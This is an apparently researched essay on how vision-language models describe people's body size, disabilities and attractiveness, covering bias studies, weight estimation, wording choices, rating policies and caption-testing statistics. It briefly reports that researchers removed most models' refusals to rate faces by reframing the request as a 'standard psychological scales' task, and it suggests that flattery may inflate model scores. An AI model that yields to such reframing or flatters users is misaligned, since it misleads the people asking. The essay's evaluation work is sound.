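The largest test of bias by body size, *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (Howard, Fraser and colleagues, 2024), is already two years old. It used 171,000 synthetic pictures of people in various jobs, grouped in sets that were nearly alike except for the person's race, gender or physical characteristics, which included "skinny" and "obese". The test asked five open models and GPT-4o for responses such as five keywords about the person's characteristics.

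The researchers used software called Perspective to score each reply's toxicity from 0 to 1, then looked at the sets with the biggest gaps between the most and least toxic replies. When the sets varied body type and gender, a picture of an "obese" person drew the most toxic reply 60 to 80 percent of the time. Only two of the ten pictures in each set showed such a person, so the figure would be about 20 percent if body size made no difference. One model used words such as "lazy" and "unprofessional" to describe obese Latino people. Models also tended to rate obese people lower for job performance.

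In the open models, the average gap within a set was between 0.14 and 0.23 when the prompt asked for keywords about the person, but at most 0.07 when it asked for a description. This suggests that asking a model for a plain caption is much safer than asking it to characterise someone. Perspective may have exaggerated the gaps if it scores "fat" as toxic even when the word is used neutrally. Howard and colleagues acknowledge that its scores may be biased for some groups.

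GPT-4o produced less toxic text but refused the keyword request for 4 to 6 percent of the pictures of obese people, about five times its rate for the other pictures. A blind user might therefore find that an app describes most of their friends but not one who is obese.

Telling a model to be fair worked less reliably here than in the disability audit. An instruction not to judge people on traits including body type narrowed the largest gaps in three of the open models and widened them in two.

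No comparable test of newer models seems to exist. Majumder (2026), a researcher at Harvard Medical School, announced a talk in October on whether models describe women's bodies differently depending on their shape. The study compares swimwear pictures of women who have waists much narrower than their hips and bust with pictures of women who don't. Majumder reports no results in the abstract, and writes that researchers still lack tools to detect when a model objectifies a body instead of describing it.

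### Can a model guess someone's weight?

There also seems to be no published test of how accurately general vision-language models estimate weight or body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. The nearest evidence comes from programs built only for this task.

Manichand, Deuber and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Scale*, trained one on about 71,000 smartphone photographs of people in a weight-loss programme. Three of the researchers worked for the company that runs it. The usual measure of error is the mean absolute percentage error:

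MAPE = average of (|estimated BMI − true BMI| ÷ true BMI) × 100%

The software's error was 7.9 percent on people from the same programme who were not in its training data, and 13 percent on a separate collection of photographs.

A woman who is 1.65 metres tall and weighs 70 kilograms has a BMI of about 25.7 (70 ÷ 1.65²), just inside the range that doctors call overweight. An error of 13 percent would put her at 22.4, which they consider healthy, or at 29.1, close to their threshold for obesity. If the program knew her height, it would be misjudging her weight by about 9 kilograms.

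Body size would probably be harder to estimate from a holiday snapshot, because participants in the weight-loss programme stood facing the camera with their whole bodies in view, and the researchers filtered out selfies and odd poses. *Multi View Body Image Based Prediction of Body Mass Index* (2023) reports that its estimator was fairly insensitive to posture but more sensitive to clothing.

A Google program estimates body fat with an average error of 2.15 percentage points, according to *Beyond BMI* (2026). But Google Research's *Seeing beyond BMI* explains that the program receives the person's sex, height and weight as well as a photograph. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well a chatbot could estimate a stranger's body fat from a picture alone.

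A model should not volunteer a person's weight or BMI. If a user asks what a stranger weighs, the model can explain that a photograph is poor evidence of weight and describe the person's build instead. Build is usually more helpful, because two people who both weigh 90 kilograms can look very different. If users want a number for their own weight, the model can give a wide range and suggest a talking scale.

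### Which word for a large body?

Fat activists use "fat" as an ordinary descriptive word, like "tall". The National Association to Advance Fat Acceptance, an American campaign group, has had the word in its name since 1969. Activists argue that avoiding the word implies being fat is too shameful to mention. Many reject "overweight", which implies a correct weight, and "obese", which treats a body as a medical condition. "Obese" is also a bad choice for a caption because doctors define it by BMI, which the model can't measure.

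However, many people still hear "fat" as an insult, and a listener can't tell whether a model's developer intended it neutrally. Someone who reclaims a word also chooses it only for themselves. Some speakers who describe themselves to blind audiences find it empowering to say they are fat, while others would find any mention of their size distressing.

The alternatives have problems too. "Plus-size" is a clothing category, so it suits a shop's website but sounds odd in a description of a surgeon. "Larger-bodied" is gentler but vague, because the reader can't tell who the person is being compared with. "Curvy" is often a compliment or a sexual remark, and it describes shape more than size.

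A model could avoid the dispute by never mentioning large bodies only if it never mentioned thin ones either. Otherwise, regular users will learn that when a description leaves out body size, the person is fat. In the test by Roxo and colleagues, Qwen's 100 most common words included "slender" and "average" but none for a large body, though few of the celebrities pictured may have been large.

By default, a model should probably describe build in a plain phrase, such as "a large woman" or "a heavyset man", and mention it only when relevant, as readily for large people as for thin ones. If the photographed person calls herself fat in the accompanying text, the model can use her word. If a blind user asks, "Is she fat?", the model should answer without correcting the user's language: "Yes, she's a large woman, with broad hips and a round stomach."

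### Scars, facial differences and mobility aids

Disabled people disagree about wording too. Person-first language, such as "a man with epilepsy", names the person before the condition. Panda and colleagues adopt it as the least harmful default but stress that preferences vary between communities. Many autistic people prefer "autistic person", and many British campaigners prefer "disabled people" because they believe that society disables them. There is much more agreement about avoiding "confined to a wheelchair", because a wheelchair lets its user get around.

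A caption can often avoid the choice by naming what is visible. "A woman in a wheelchair" and "a man with a white cane" are clear and don't require a diagnosis. A caption should usually mention a mobility aid when the picture shows the whole person, because the aid is part of how they are moving or sitting. It doesn't need to explain the aid, since the photograph doesn't show whether the woman can walk or how long she has used the chair.

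Changing Faces, a British charity for people with scars, marks and conditions that affect their appearance, uses the term "visible difference". The term is a respectful name for a group, but it is too vague to describe one person, because a listener who hears "a woman with a visible difference" can't tell what the difference is. "A scar runs from her left ear to her chin" is better. "Burn victim" is worse than either, because a model that uses it is guessing at the cause and presenting her as someone to pity.

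In 2018, Changing Faces began a campaign called "I Am Not Your Villain" against films that use scars to mark characters as evil. A model that has learned from descriptions of such films could easily write "a menacing scar", adding a judgment that comes from the film convention rather than from the scar itself.

Deciding whether to mention a facial difference is harder than deciding whether to mention a wheelchair. Sighted people would notice a large birthmark at once, but in a one-line caption it could seem to be the point of the picture. The model should normally leave it out of short captions and include it when a user asks what the person looks like. It can list the birthmark among other features, as in "She has curly brown hair, a birthmark across her right cheek and round glasses." Putting the birthmark first, or after "unfortunately" or "but", would present it as a defect.

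### Three captions rewritten

| Setting | Poor caption | Better caption |
|---|---|---|
| A clothes shop | "A curvy queen proves that confidence has no size in this stunning red dress." | "A plus-size woman wears a red wrap dress. It fits closely at the waist, hangs loose over her hips and ends at the knee." |
| A local sports page | "Despite being confined to a wheelchair, an inspiring young man refuses to give up on basketball." | "A young man in a sports wheelchair shoots at a basketball hoop while two opponents reach for the ball." |
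| A family album, after a request for detail | "A brave burn survivor smiles through her pain as she turns 40." | "A woman with short black hair and scars on her left cheek and neck grins as she blows out the candles on a cake." |

The first rewrite describes the build and the fit instead of giving praise. The second leaves out "refuses to give up" because nothing suggests that the player thought of stopping. The third still mentions the scars, since the user asked for detail, but leaves out the claims about pain, cause and bravery. It also leaves out her age, unless the cake or the album shows it.

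### When build is relevant

A person's build matters most when someone has to act on the description, such as a shopper choosing clothes. If a shop lists the height and size of the woman wearing a garment, the vision-language model should use those figures instead of guessing.

In a missing-person appeal, the model should describe the person as specifically as the picture allows. A scar or an unusual walking stick may be the most useful detail. The model should take height and weight from the text of the appeal. The person may have gained or lost weight since the photograph was taken, so "slim in this photograph" is safer than "slim".

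If a user asks what a man on a dating profile looks like, the model can reasonably mention his build. It should describe his build in the same tone it uses for his hair, without reassuring the user that he carries it well. If the user asks only what he is holding, his build is irrelevant.

Build is also irrelevant in most pictures of people at work, at meetings or with friends. Mentioning it alongside food or exercise can mislead. Both details in "A heavyset man eats a burger" may be accurate, but together they imply that one explains the other. "A man eats a burger at a picnic table" avoids this. The model should be just as careful with "a thin woman eats a salad".

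## Should a model rate someone's attractiveness when asked?

People ask chatbots to score their own faces and other people's. A rule against unrequested remarks doesn't apply to these requests. Whether a model should answer depends partly on what the user would learn from its score.

### How models' scores compare with people's

The most direct evidence comes from Grandas, Cely-Acosta and colleagues (2026), in *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder*. They asked GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.20 to rate photographs of 102 faces that 2,513 people had already rated. The scale ran from 1 ("much less attractive than average") to 7 ("much more attractive than average"). The people pictured all faced the camera with a neutral expression and were about 28 years old on average.

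All five researchers work for Qoves, a company that sells personalised beauty advice, and four of them own part of it. Qoves could benefit from their conclusion that ordinary chatbots overrate faces, because it sells an alternative. But the researchers registered their analysis plan in advance and used photographs and human ratings that another laboratory had collected, which limited their ability to influence the result.

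In early trials, some models refused to rate anyone. The researchers then added an instruction that described the task as rating faces "on standard psychological scales" and asked for only a number. After that, only Claude refused, turning down 10 of 612 requests. A model's score for the same face varies between attempts, so the researchers averaged multiple attempts, from six for GPT and Claude to 41 for Grok.

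| Rater | Average score | Rank correlation with one person | Rank correlation with people's average | Absolute agreement with one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 3.02 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| GPT, Claude and Gemini | 4.41 to 4.69 | 0.43 to 0.46 | 0.74 to 0.76 | At most 0.19 |
| Grok | 5.21 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.08 |

Rank correlation is 1 when two raters put the faces in the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated. Absolute agreement is close to 1 only when they also give nearly the same scores. Three of the models came closer to the average person's ordering than a typical individual did, but their scores matched people's poorly.

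The comparison of rankings somewhat favours the models, because averaging removes random variation from their scores, while each person rated a face only once. *Comparing ChatGPT with human judgements of social traits from face photographs* (Kramer, 2025) tested single answers instead. *ChatGPT's social trait judgments align with human impressions, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) reports that ChatGPT's ratings of 40 faces correlated at 0.52 with people's average ratings. Its first and second ratings of the same faces correlated at 0.64, compared with 0.74 for people who rated them twice. A user who asks once therefore gets a less reliable answer than the table suggests.

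### How a model can get the order right and the scores wrong

Suppose a person and a model rate five faces:

| Rater | Face A | Face B | Face C | Face D | Face E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Model | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 4.6 |

They disagree only about the order of C and D, so two faces are each one place out. For n faces, the rank correlation is:

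ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ [n × (n² − 1)] = 1 − (6 × 2) ÷ (5 × 24) = 0.9

Grandas and colleagues measured absolute agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). For two raters, their version of it works out as:

ICC = 2 × covariance ÷ [variance of person's scores + variance of model's scores + (gap between averages)² − variance of the differences ÷ n]

Variance measures how spread out a set of scores is, and covariance measures how much two sets rise and fall together. Here the result is 0.9 ÷ (2.5 + 0.1 + 2.56 − 0.34), or about 0.19. The ranking is nearly perfect, but the agreement is no better than the best in the study.

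Subtracting 1.6 from each of the model's scores would make the two averages equal without changing the order of the faces. The ICC would rise only to 0.40, because the model's scores would still span less than one point while the person's span four.

Training on web captions may teach a model which faces people call beautiful, and so how to rank them. If people prefer agreeable answers, later tuning the model on their ratings of its answers could raise every attractiveness score without changing the ranking.

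Grandas and colleagues suggest this kind of flattery as a possible explanation, but they didn't test it. No model gave any face the lowest score, which is consistent with flattery, but only Grok ever gave the highest, so the models also seem to avoid extremes. Their scores may also reflect a different average, because a well-lit studio portrait could score highly compared with the careless snapshots in a model's training data.

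The study shows that models are more generous than these raters, but it doesn't show whose scores were right. If 4 means average, people rated the typical face a whole point below average, and GPT's 4.41 was closer to the middle. But someone who asks for a score usually wants to know how other people see them, and a generous score misleads them about that. A woman who gets a 5 from Grok will probably take it as a compliment, although it is slightly below the average that Grok gave these faces.

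### What one number leaves out

People agree considerably about looks, but far from completely. Grandas and colleagues cite two earlier studies, both of which estimated that shared taste accounts for roughly 60 percent of the variance in attractiveness ratings and individual taste for the other 40 percent.

A single score can reflect only the shared part. The ratings that people gave in the London face collection, which Grandas and colleagues used, had a standard deviation of 1.57 points. If the same split applied to them, individual taste alone would have a standard deviation of:

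√0.4 × 1.57 ≈ 1 point

If ratings follow a bell curve, about a third of viewers would then rate a face more than a point above or below the score predicted from shared taste. Even a perfectly calibrated "4" would be a poor guide to what any one person thinks. Raters agree most about very attractive and very unattractive faces, so a score is least informative for the ordinary faces most people have.

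Which faces people agree are attractive also depends on the group being asked. Americans tend to prefer straight, square teeth, but among the Aka, a central African people who often shave their teeth to points, one woman compared square teeth to a chimpanzee's. The raters in the London collection were mostly young women, and nobody recorded their ethnic background. Practical Dermatology's *AI Beauty Tools May Favor Narrower Facial Aesthetic Standards* (2026) describes a brief review's argument that AI beauty tools may converge on a narrow, often Westernised type of face.

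An attractiveness score partly reflects age and sex, which the user already knows. In the study by Grandas and colleagues, people scored a face about 0.4 points lower for every ten years of age, and most of the models showed a similar drop. People also scored men's faces 0.65 points lower than women's, while the models' gap was only 0.1 to 0.2. A man who gets a low score can't tell how much of it is due to his age.

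A still photograph doesn't show how someone moves or talks. When a writer for NewBeauty tried a rating app, its output included the caveat that attractiveness depends partly on expression and presence, "which a still photo cannot capture". The app still gave the writer an overall score, and a 5.2 for the hairline lowered it.

### When models credit attractive people with other virtues

People tend to assume that good-looking people have other good qualities, a bias known as the halo effect. Gulati, Martinez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) had 2,748 people rate photographs of 462 individuals with and without a beauty filter. The same individuals got higher ratings for intelligence and trustworthiness with the filter on.

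Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues (2025), in *Beauty and the Bias*, gave these pairs of photographs to seven open models. They asked 91 questions about jobs, character and circumstances such as wealth. For each question, the model had to choose between two answers, such as "confident" and "insecure". They varied the order of the answers so that a tendency to pick the first wouldn't affect the result.

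On average, the filter changed a model's pattern of answers for about 84 percent of the questions. For the 33 questions that contrasted a good trait with a bad one, the figure was about 93 percent, and the change almost always favoured the filtered faces. The paper's abstract gives slightly higher figures. The filter also strengthened gender bias in five of the seven models.

These percentages count how often a difference was statistically significant, not how large it was. With 462 pairs of photographs, even a small difference can be significant. A filter may also make people look younger or healthier, so the effect may not be due to beauty alone. But a filter doesn't change how honest someone is, so any change in a model's answer about honesty is a mistake.

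Kramer found a halo effect in ChatGPT too. ChatGPT first chose the more attractive of two faces, then chose which person was more intelligent, more sociable and more confident. Dolan reports that it picked the more attractive face for at least one of these traits in 92.5 percent of comparisons. Tossing a coin for each trait would do so 87.5 percent of the time (1 − 0.5³), so the experiment with beauty filters is better evidence. In a conference poster, *Generative AI Exhibits the Attractiveness Halo Effect*, Yonemitsu and Imano (2026) also report that AI rated attractive faces as more intelligent and trustworthy.

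Because of the halo effect, a rating can affect more than how someone feels about their looks. Suppose a manager uploads photographs of two colleagues, asks which is better-looking and then asks who should present to a client. A model's reply depends on the whole conversation, so its first answer could influence its second, although none of these studies tested that sequence. If the model rated the colleagues 8 and 5, the manager might also favour the higher-rated one without asking the model who should present. Lookism can deny people opportunities such as a client presentation.

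Refusing to give scores wouldn't remove the halo effect, because the models in the filter experiment showed it without first rating anyone's looks. A developer would also have to stop the model from judging character or ability from a face. Some rating apps make such judgments. The one NewBeauty's writer tried gave its highest mark to a feature that, in its description, "reads as trustworthy and approachable".

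### Does it harm people to seek a score?

No study has yet established that scores from AI harm the people who ask for them. The nearest research concerns feedback from other people.

Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Appearance anxiety and appearance-management behaviors on Chinese social media*, surveyed 339 young Chinese women twice, six months apart. Women who were more anxious about their looks in the first survey were using beauty filters, looking up beauty advice and posting pictures to get likes and comments more by the second. Women who did more of these things at first were also more anxious later. After adjusting for each woman's starting levels, the standardised effects of anxiety on these behaviours were 0.28 to 0.39, and those of the behaviours on anxiety were 0.38 to 0.50.

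These results fit a loop in which anxious people seek reassurance, get little lasting relief and seek it again. If that loop exists, a flattering score might not help an anxious user much. But the study can't prove that one caused the other, because a generally worried temperament could lead to both.

*When Help Is Harm* (2025) examined 8,072 comments from a forum about "looksmaxxing", the pursuit of the best possible looks. The forum gets 6 million visitors a month, mainly young men and teenage boys, according to Dalhousie University's *Media Releases and Opportunities* (2025). The sociologist Michael Halpin, who led the study, describes threads where members post pictures for others to rate "objectively". Members criticise asymmetrical faces and brow ridges and recommend changes as drastic as leg-lengthening surgery. *When Help Is Harm* argues that the forum treats its users as failed men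 and encourages them to harm themselves.

The comments show what members tell each other, but not how the same men would have felt without the forum. Many were probably unhappy about their looks before they joined. The raters were people, some of them deliberately cruel, whereas the chatbots that Grandas and colleagues tested were unusually generous.

Teenagers warrant more concern. *Navigating Beauty Standards on Social Media* explains that their bodies are changing while acceptance by their peers is becoming more important, and that they use social media partly to get feedback on their looks. In RNZ's *'No filter can fix that face'*, researchers describe their study of 26 girls aged 14 to 18, in which the brain areas that responded to body-shaming posts included some involved in emotional pain. The study was small, and a brain scan can't show whether the posts did lasting damage.

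Research on AI and body image is still sparse. In *When the AI Self Becomes the Ideal Self*, Soman, Mishra and Chakladar (2026) searched two databases and found only eight studies that met their criteria, which were about filters and avatars rather than attractiveness scores.

The psychologist Dawn Branley-Bell argues that a "4" from AI can feel like a scientific result, whereas a person calling someone unattractive sounds like an opinion. She also worries that an abusive partner could use a low score to belittle someone. The Korea Times' *AI beauty ratings raise concerns for young people* (2026), which summarises her argument, also describes services that compare users' faces in real time and declare a winner while viewers mock the loser. The article acknowledges that there is no direct evidence yet that AI ratings cause eating disorders or that abusers use them to belittle their partners.

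Commercial incentives are another reason for caution. According to Grandas and colleagues, several dozen apps and websites rate looks, and some have had more than 7 million downloads. A Sunday Telegraph article shared by the Australian Psychological Society reported that some apps point out flaws, suggest products to fix them and earn money from the brands when users click on links. One of them, Level Max, confirmed that it may receive a commission and said that it discourages dangerous trends. Such an app can profit from finding faults, and a chatbot company can profit from pleasing its users, so neither has much incentive to give an accurate score.

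### Four policies, tested on two requests

Suppose a blind man about to leave for a wedding photographs himself and asks, "How do I look?" Another user uploads a photo of a colleague and asks for a score out of ten. A company could choose among at least four policies for requests like these.

**Refusing all ratings** works well for the colleague's photo, because she never agreed to be scored and the user loses little without a number. In the trials by Grandas and colleagues, one refusal began, "I can't provide attractiveness ratings of people's faces", which is a reasonable reply to this user.

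A refusal would be a poor reply to the blind man, who probably wants to know whether anything is wrong with his suit. A model trained to avoid judging looks could easily mistake his question for a request for a rating. Refusals are also easy to bypass. In the study, a short instruction removed nearly all of them, and a company building a rating app on one of these models could add a similar instruction.

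**A model could rate users' own photos but nobody else's.** The argument for this policy is that the person being scored has consented by asking. The blind man would get a score, perhaps a 7, but wouldn't learn that his collar is folded under. The other user would get a refusal unless he claimed that the colleague's photo was of himself, which the model can't reliably check.

This policy also permits scores when people ask about their own faces, which is where the research on body image is most worrying. The colleague may never learn her score, but these people always will, and many of them will be teenagers. If the model declined to rate anyone who might be under 18, it would also have to turn away many adults in their twenties.

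**The model could give concrete feedback without a score.** It could tell the blind man, "Your tie is straight, but your collar is folded under on the left and there's a white mark on your right lapel. The light is behind you, so your face is in shadow." He can fix the collar before he leaves, and he knows from the remark about the light that the model may have missed something on his face.

Some blind people already use AI to check their appearance. *Emerging Practices for Large Multimodal Model (LMM) Assistance* (2024) describes a woman who used Be My AI to check the colour, placement and balance of her makeup, and to lay out an outfit before a race. Some participants welcomed its suggestions about clothes, while others preferred to choose for themselves. A participant interviewed by Sharma and colleagues said she would prepare differently for a date, a funeral or a film, so a model may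 need to ask where the user is going before giving advice.

Concrete feedback can still be harmful, as when men on the looksmaxxing forum critique each other's brow ridges in detail. The model should therefore keep to things the user can easily change, such as grooming, clothes and lighting, unless the user asks about something else. It should also report problems plainly, because the user can't learn what to fix from a generic compliment.

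Under this policy, the model would rarely have a reason to comment on the grooming of a user's colleague. But if the user is choosing a picture of her for the staff website, the model can say that the second photo is sharper and that her eyes are open in it, because it is comparing photos of one person instead of ranking people.

The main drawback is that the policy can seem evasive. If the blind man says, "I know my collar's fine. Am I good-looking?", more advice about lighting won't answer his question.

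**The model should answer candidly and state the limits.** The blind man can't compare his face with other people's as sighted people can, and his friends may be too polite to tell him the truth. Many blind people don't want someone else's verdict on beauty, but he asked for one, and an adult can reasonably expect an answer to a question about himself.

A good answer would probably use words rather than a number: "From this photo, I'd guess that most people would find you about average-looking, but opinions would vary a lot. AI models also tend to rate faces more generously than people do." The last sentence is important because saying that opinions vary warns the user that any one person may disagree with the model, but not that the model's guess is likely to be too high. A range such as "5 to 7" has the same problem if the whole range is too high. Even with both warnings, the user may remember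 only "average-looking".

Stating the score's limits protects the user from trusting it too much, but it doesn't help the colleague, who has still been rated without being asked. The best case for answering is a blind employee who wonders whether people find a new manager attractive, since his sighted coworkers can judge for themselves. Even so, he would do better to ask a friend whose taste he knows. If he wants to picture the manager, the model can describe her face and clothes.

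When a user asks how they look in their own photo, concrete feedback is the best default because it is useful to most people who ask and doesn't depend on anyone's taste in faces. If an adult then asks directly for an opinion of their looks, a candid answer in words is easier to defend than a number, which looks more exact than it is. If a user asks for a colleague's score, the model should briefly decline and offer to describe the photo.

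## How can descriptions of people be tested?

A company that bans unrequested remarks may still not know how often its model makes them. If only a few percent of captions contain such remarks, a few dozen captions are too few to estimate the rate well. The scores researchers normally give captions don't help much either, because they measure something else.

### What standard caption scores reward

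Many scores compare a model's caption with reference captions that people wrote for the same picture. One of them, ROUGE, measures how many of the reference's words the model reproduced. A model can therefore score higher by calling someone beautiful if the reference does too. For example, if the reference is "A beautiful woman in a red dress smiles at the camera", the caption "A beautiful woman in a red dress" reproduces seven of its 11 words (64 percent), while "A woman in a red dress" reproduces six (55 percent).

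A model may lose points for calling a woman beautiful when the reference doesn't, but no more than for adding a fact that the reference's writer happened to leave out. BLEU, another common score, measures roughly what share of the model's words also appear in the reference. If the reference is "A woman in a red dress", then "A gorgeous woman in a red dress" and "A tall woman in a red dress" would each match on six words out of seven, although "gorgeous" is an appraisal and "tall" is a physical feature.

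Measuring how much a caption's wording overlaps with a reference caption catches some errors. Qiu, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Image Captioning*, give the example of a reference that reads "a photo of a woman who is a doctor". CIDEr, an overlap score, is 0.61 for "a woman who is a doctor" and 0.33 for "a man who is a doctor". The correct caption scores higher because the reference has the right word. If the reference said "a pretty doctor", CIDEr would favour captions that included "pretty".

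Other scores need no reference. CLIPScore uses the vectors that CLIP computes for a picture and a caption:

CLIPScore = max(cos(picture, caption), 0)

Because CLIP learned from web captions, adding "gorgeous" to a caption for a woman's picture could raise the caption's CLIPScore. Qiu and colleagues found a related bias, though they didn't test compliments. For each of about 92,000 pictures, they compared the CLIPScores of two captions that differed only in gender. For 55 percent of the professions, activities and objects, CLIPScore was significantly better at picking the right caption for one sex than for the other. It did better on women in pictures of makeup artists and necklaces, and better on men in pictures of miners and basketball.

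A captioning model and a version with less gender bias also had nearly the same CLIPScore, 76.3 and 76.2. When the researchers trained the model to maximise CLIPScore, its gender errors on their pictures rose from 6.3 to 6.8 percent. The rise is small, but a developer who watched only the score would have thought the model was improving.

### Do the scores match blind users' preferences?

Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues (2022), in *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility*, asked 16 blind and low-vision people to rate 68 descriptions, each placed in a Wikipedia article. The correlation between CLIPScore and the participants' overall ratings was only 0.075.

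One reason is that CLIPScore doesn't factor in the article. For example, a photograph of a park shows a gazebo with a sculpture in front of it. A careful description of the gazebo is useful in an article about gazebos and nearly useless in one about sculpture, but it gets the same CLIPScore in both. The participants' overall ratings depended about equally on whether they could imagine the picture and whether the details were relevant to the article. The researchers changed the formula to reward descriptions that resembled the article and captured what the picture added to it. This raised the correlation to 0.20, which is still weak.

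Automatic scores matched blind and low-vision people's ratings just as poorly for navigation. In *Can LVLMs and Automatic Metrics Capture Underlying Preferences of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (An, Kim and colleagues, 2025), eight blind and low-vision people rated street and indoor descriptions. CLIPScore had a rank correlation of 0.51 with human ratings in a standard collection of captions, but −0.02 with these participants' overall ratings. The best existing score reached only 0.10.

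The problem may be partly that no single score could satisfy everyone. In the first round, pairs of participants who answered the same questions agreed only 22 to 41 percent of the time. The descriptions were also about kerbs and obstacles, so the result may not apply exactly to pictures of people.

Reference-based scores have a similar weakness. Kapur and Kreiss (2024) found in *Reference-Based Metrics Are Biased Against Blind and Low-Vision Users' Image Description Preferences* that these scores correlate more strongly with sighted people's ratings than with blind people's. Description length seems to be one reason for the difference. In the Wikipedia study, blind participants tended to prefer longer descriptions and sighted participants didn't.

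Detail that readers want can also lower a caption's overlap score. In *Vision-Language Models under Cultural and Inclusive Considerations*, Karamolegkou, Rust and colleagues (2024) asked six models for captions with and without cultural detail. The request for detail cut one model's CIDEr score from 71.5 to 14.8. Yet the people who ranked the captions preferred the detailed versions from four of the six models.

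None of these studies counted remarks on people's looks. But if a standard score misses so much of what makes a description useful, developers need to count those remarks directly and ask people to judge the description's other qualities.

### Building a test

A good test starts with people who agree to take part. Qiu and colleagues gathered pictures with Creative Commons licences and avoided social media. Such a licence covers copyright, but the person in the picture may never have agreed to anything. Recruiting volunteers is better, as long as they are warned that a model will describe their bodies and that the descriptions may be rude, and are allowed to withdraw later. Volunteers can also give their date of birth, height and the words they use for themselves, so testers can check estimates with measures such as mean absolute error.

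The testers then make matched pairs of photos. They might photograph a woman and a man of about the same age and build at the same desk, in the same pose and similar clothes. To test a trait like grey hair, they can photograph one person with and without a wig. Some situations are hard to match. Ordinary swimwear, for example, covers a woman's chest but not a man's, so wetsuits would make a fairer pair. The test also needs many different people. If 1,000 pairs show only 20 faces, a model may repeat the same remark about one striking face dozens of times.

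Each picture should appear with several requests and in several settings, because these determine whether a remark is unrequested. Take the statement "She is slim":

| Request | Setting | How to count "She is slim" |
|---|---|---|
| "Describe this image" | Staff directory | Unrequested mention |
| "Describe this image" | Clothes shop, for the person modelling a dress | Relevant detail |
| "What does the sign behind her say?" | Any | Unrequested mention |
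| "What is her build?" | Dating profile | Answer |

Kreiss and colleagues paired each picture with three articles and each article with three pictures, which let them separate the effect of the picture from that of the article. A test of descriptions of people could combine photographs and web pages in the same way. In a study by Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel, 12 blind and low-vision people rated descriptions written with text from the page significantly higher for quality and relevance than descriptions written without it.

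A model may also caption the same image differently each time, so testers should repeat each request. In *CANVAS*, Nagarajan (2026) had three models each describe 50 artworks once, and acknowledges that this left the variation between runs unknown.

Next, coders divide each output into statements and label each one as a feature statement, an estimate, an appraisal, a sexualised description or an ungrounded inference. They also record whether the request called for the statement and whether the picture supports it. For pairs that differ in disability, they could add the categories from the audit by Panda and colleagues (interpretation, stereotype and framing). Replacing words like "woman" and "he" before the coders see the text helps, because they may judge "toned arms" differently depending on the person's gender.

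Two coders should label the same sample independently. The share of captions on which they agree can mislead, because most captions contain no remark. If each coder flagged a random 6 percent, they would still agree 89 percent of the time (0.94² + 0.06²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Coders who agreed on 90 percent of such captions would have a kappa of only about 0.11, so their labels would be nearly worthless.

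Different groups of people should judge different aspects of a description. Kim, An and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* that sighted people can't authentically judge a blind person's subjective experience, so they asked sighted people to rate things visible in the picture, such as whether a direction was right. In a test of descriptions of people, sighted coders can check the facts, and blind and low-vision users can judge whether the description was useful and its tone was right. The people photographed can say whether they would mind a friend, a colleague or a stranger hearing it.

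Testers should report ratings from the people who use a description separately from ratings from the people it describes. If a shopper needs the word "heavyset" and the man in the picture hates it, an average of the two ratings would hide the disagreement.

Percentages can make a small panel's results look more conclusive than they are. In *Mind The Gap (MTG-AD)* (2026), seven blind and low-vision people compared human and AI audio descriptions of videos. They preferred the human version in 15 of 28 comparisons (53.6 percent), so changing one answer would have produced a tie.

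### A worked case

The basic measure for each group is:

Rate of unrequested mentions = captions with at least one unrequested mention ÷ all captions for that group

For n matched pairs of a woman and a man, let b be the number of pairs with a remark only in the woman's caption, and c the number with a remark only in the man's. Then:

Gap = (b − c) ÷ n

Standard error = √[b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n] ÷ n

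95% interval = gap ± 1.96 × standard error

Suppose a model describes 1,000 pairs after the request "Describe this image", and the coders find:

| | Remark on the man | No remark on the man |
|---|---|---|
| **Remark on the woman** | 12 | 72 |
| **No remark on the woman** | 19 | 897 |

The model remarked on 84 of the women (8.4 percent) and 31 of the men (3.1 percent). The gap is (72 − 19) ÷ 1,000, or 5.3 percentage points. The standard error is √(91 − 2.8) ÷ 1,000, or about 0.94 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 3.5 to 7.1 points.

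The 12 pairs with two remarks raise both rates but don't affect the gap. The evidence for a difference comes from the 91 pairs in which the model treated the two people differently. If sex made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 72 to 19 would be less than one in a million. This calculation is an exact McNemar test, which Nagarajan used to compare models that had described the same artworks.

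The interval assumes the pairs are independent, so it would be too narrow if the same faces appeared in multiple pairs. It applies only to these photographs and this request.

A company should publish the rates as well as the gap, because the gap would be zero both for a model that commented on everybody's looks and for one that never commented on anybody's.

The worst remarks need a different calculation because even one is too many, and a perfect result on a small test is weak evidence that a model won't make them. Suppose a model describes 1,000 pictures of teenagers without sexualising any of them. Its true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, because a model with that rate would have a 5 percent chance of passing this test (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, a million captions of such pictures would include about 3,000 sexualised descriptions of minors.

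### Word lists, model judges and synthetic faces

Coding thousands of captions by hand is slow, so developers will want to automate it. The simplest method is to search for words like "beautiful" and "curvy". Nagarajan used word lists to check what descriptions of art mentioned, and the most common "texture" word was "soft", which often described the light. A list for remarks on looks would likewise flag "a man admires a beautiful view", though the phrase doesn't describe his looks. It would also miss "still turning heads at 60" and "the camera loves her", which contain no obvious word to search for.

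People can estimate how much a list misses by reading a random sample of the captions it didn't flag. Suppose the list flags 60 captions out of 1,000, and coders find 10 remarks in a sample of 200 from the other 940. The unflagged captions then probably contain about 47 remarks (10 ÷ 200 × 940), almost as many as the list could have found.

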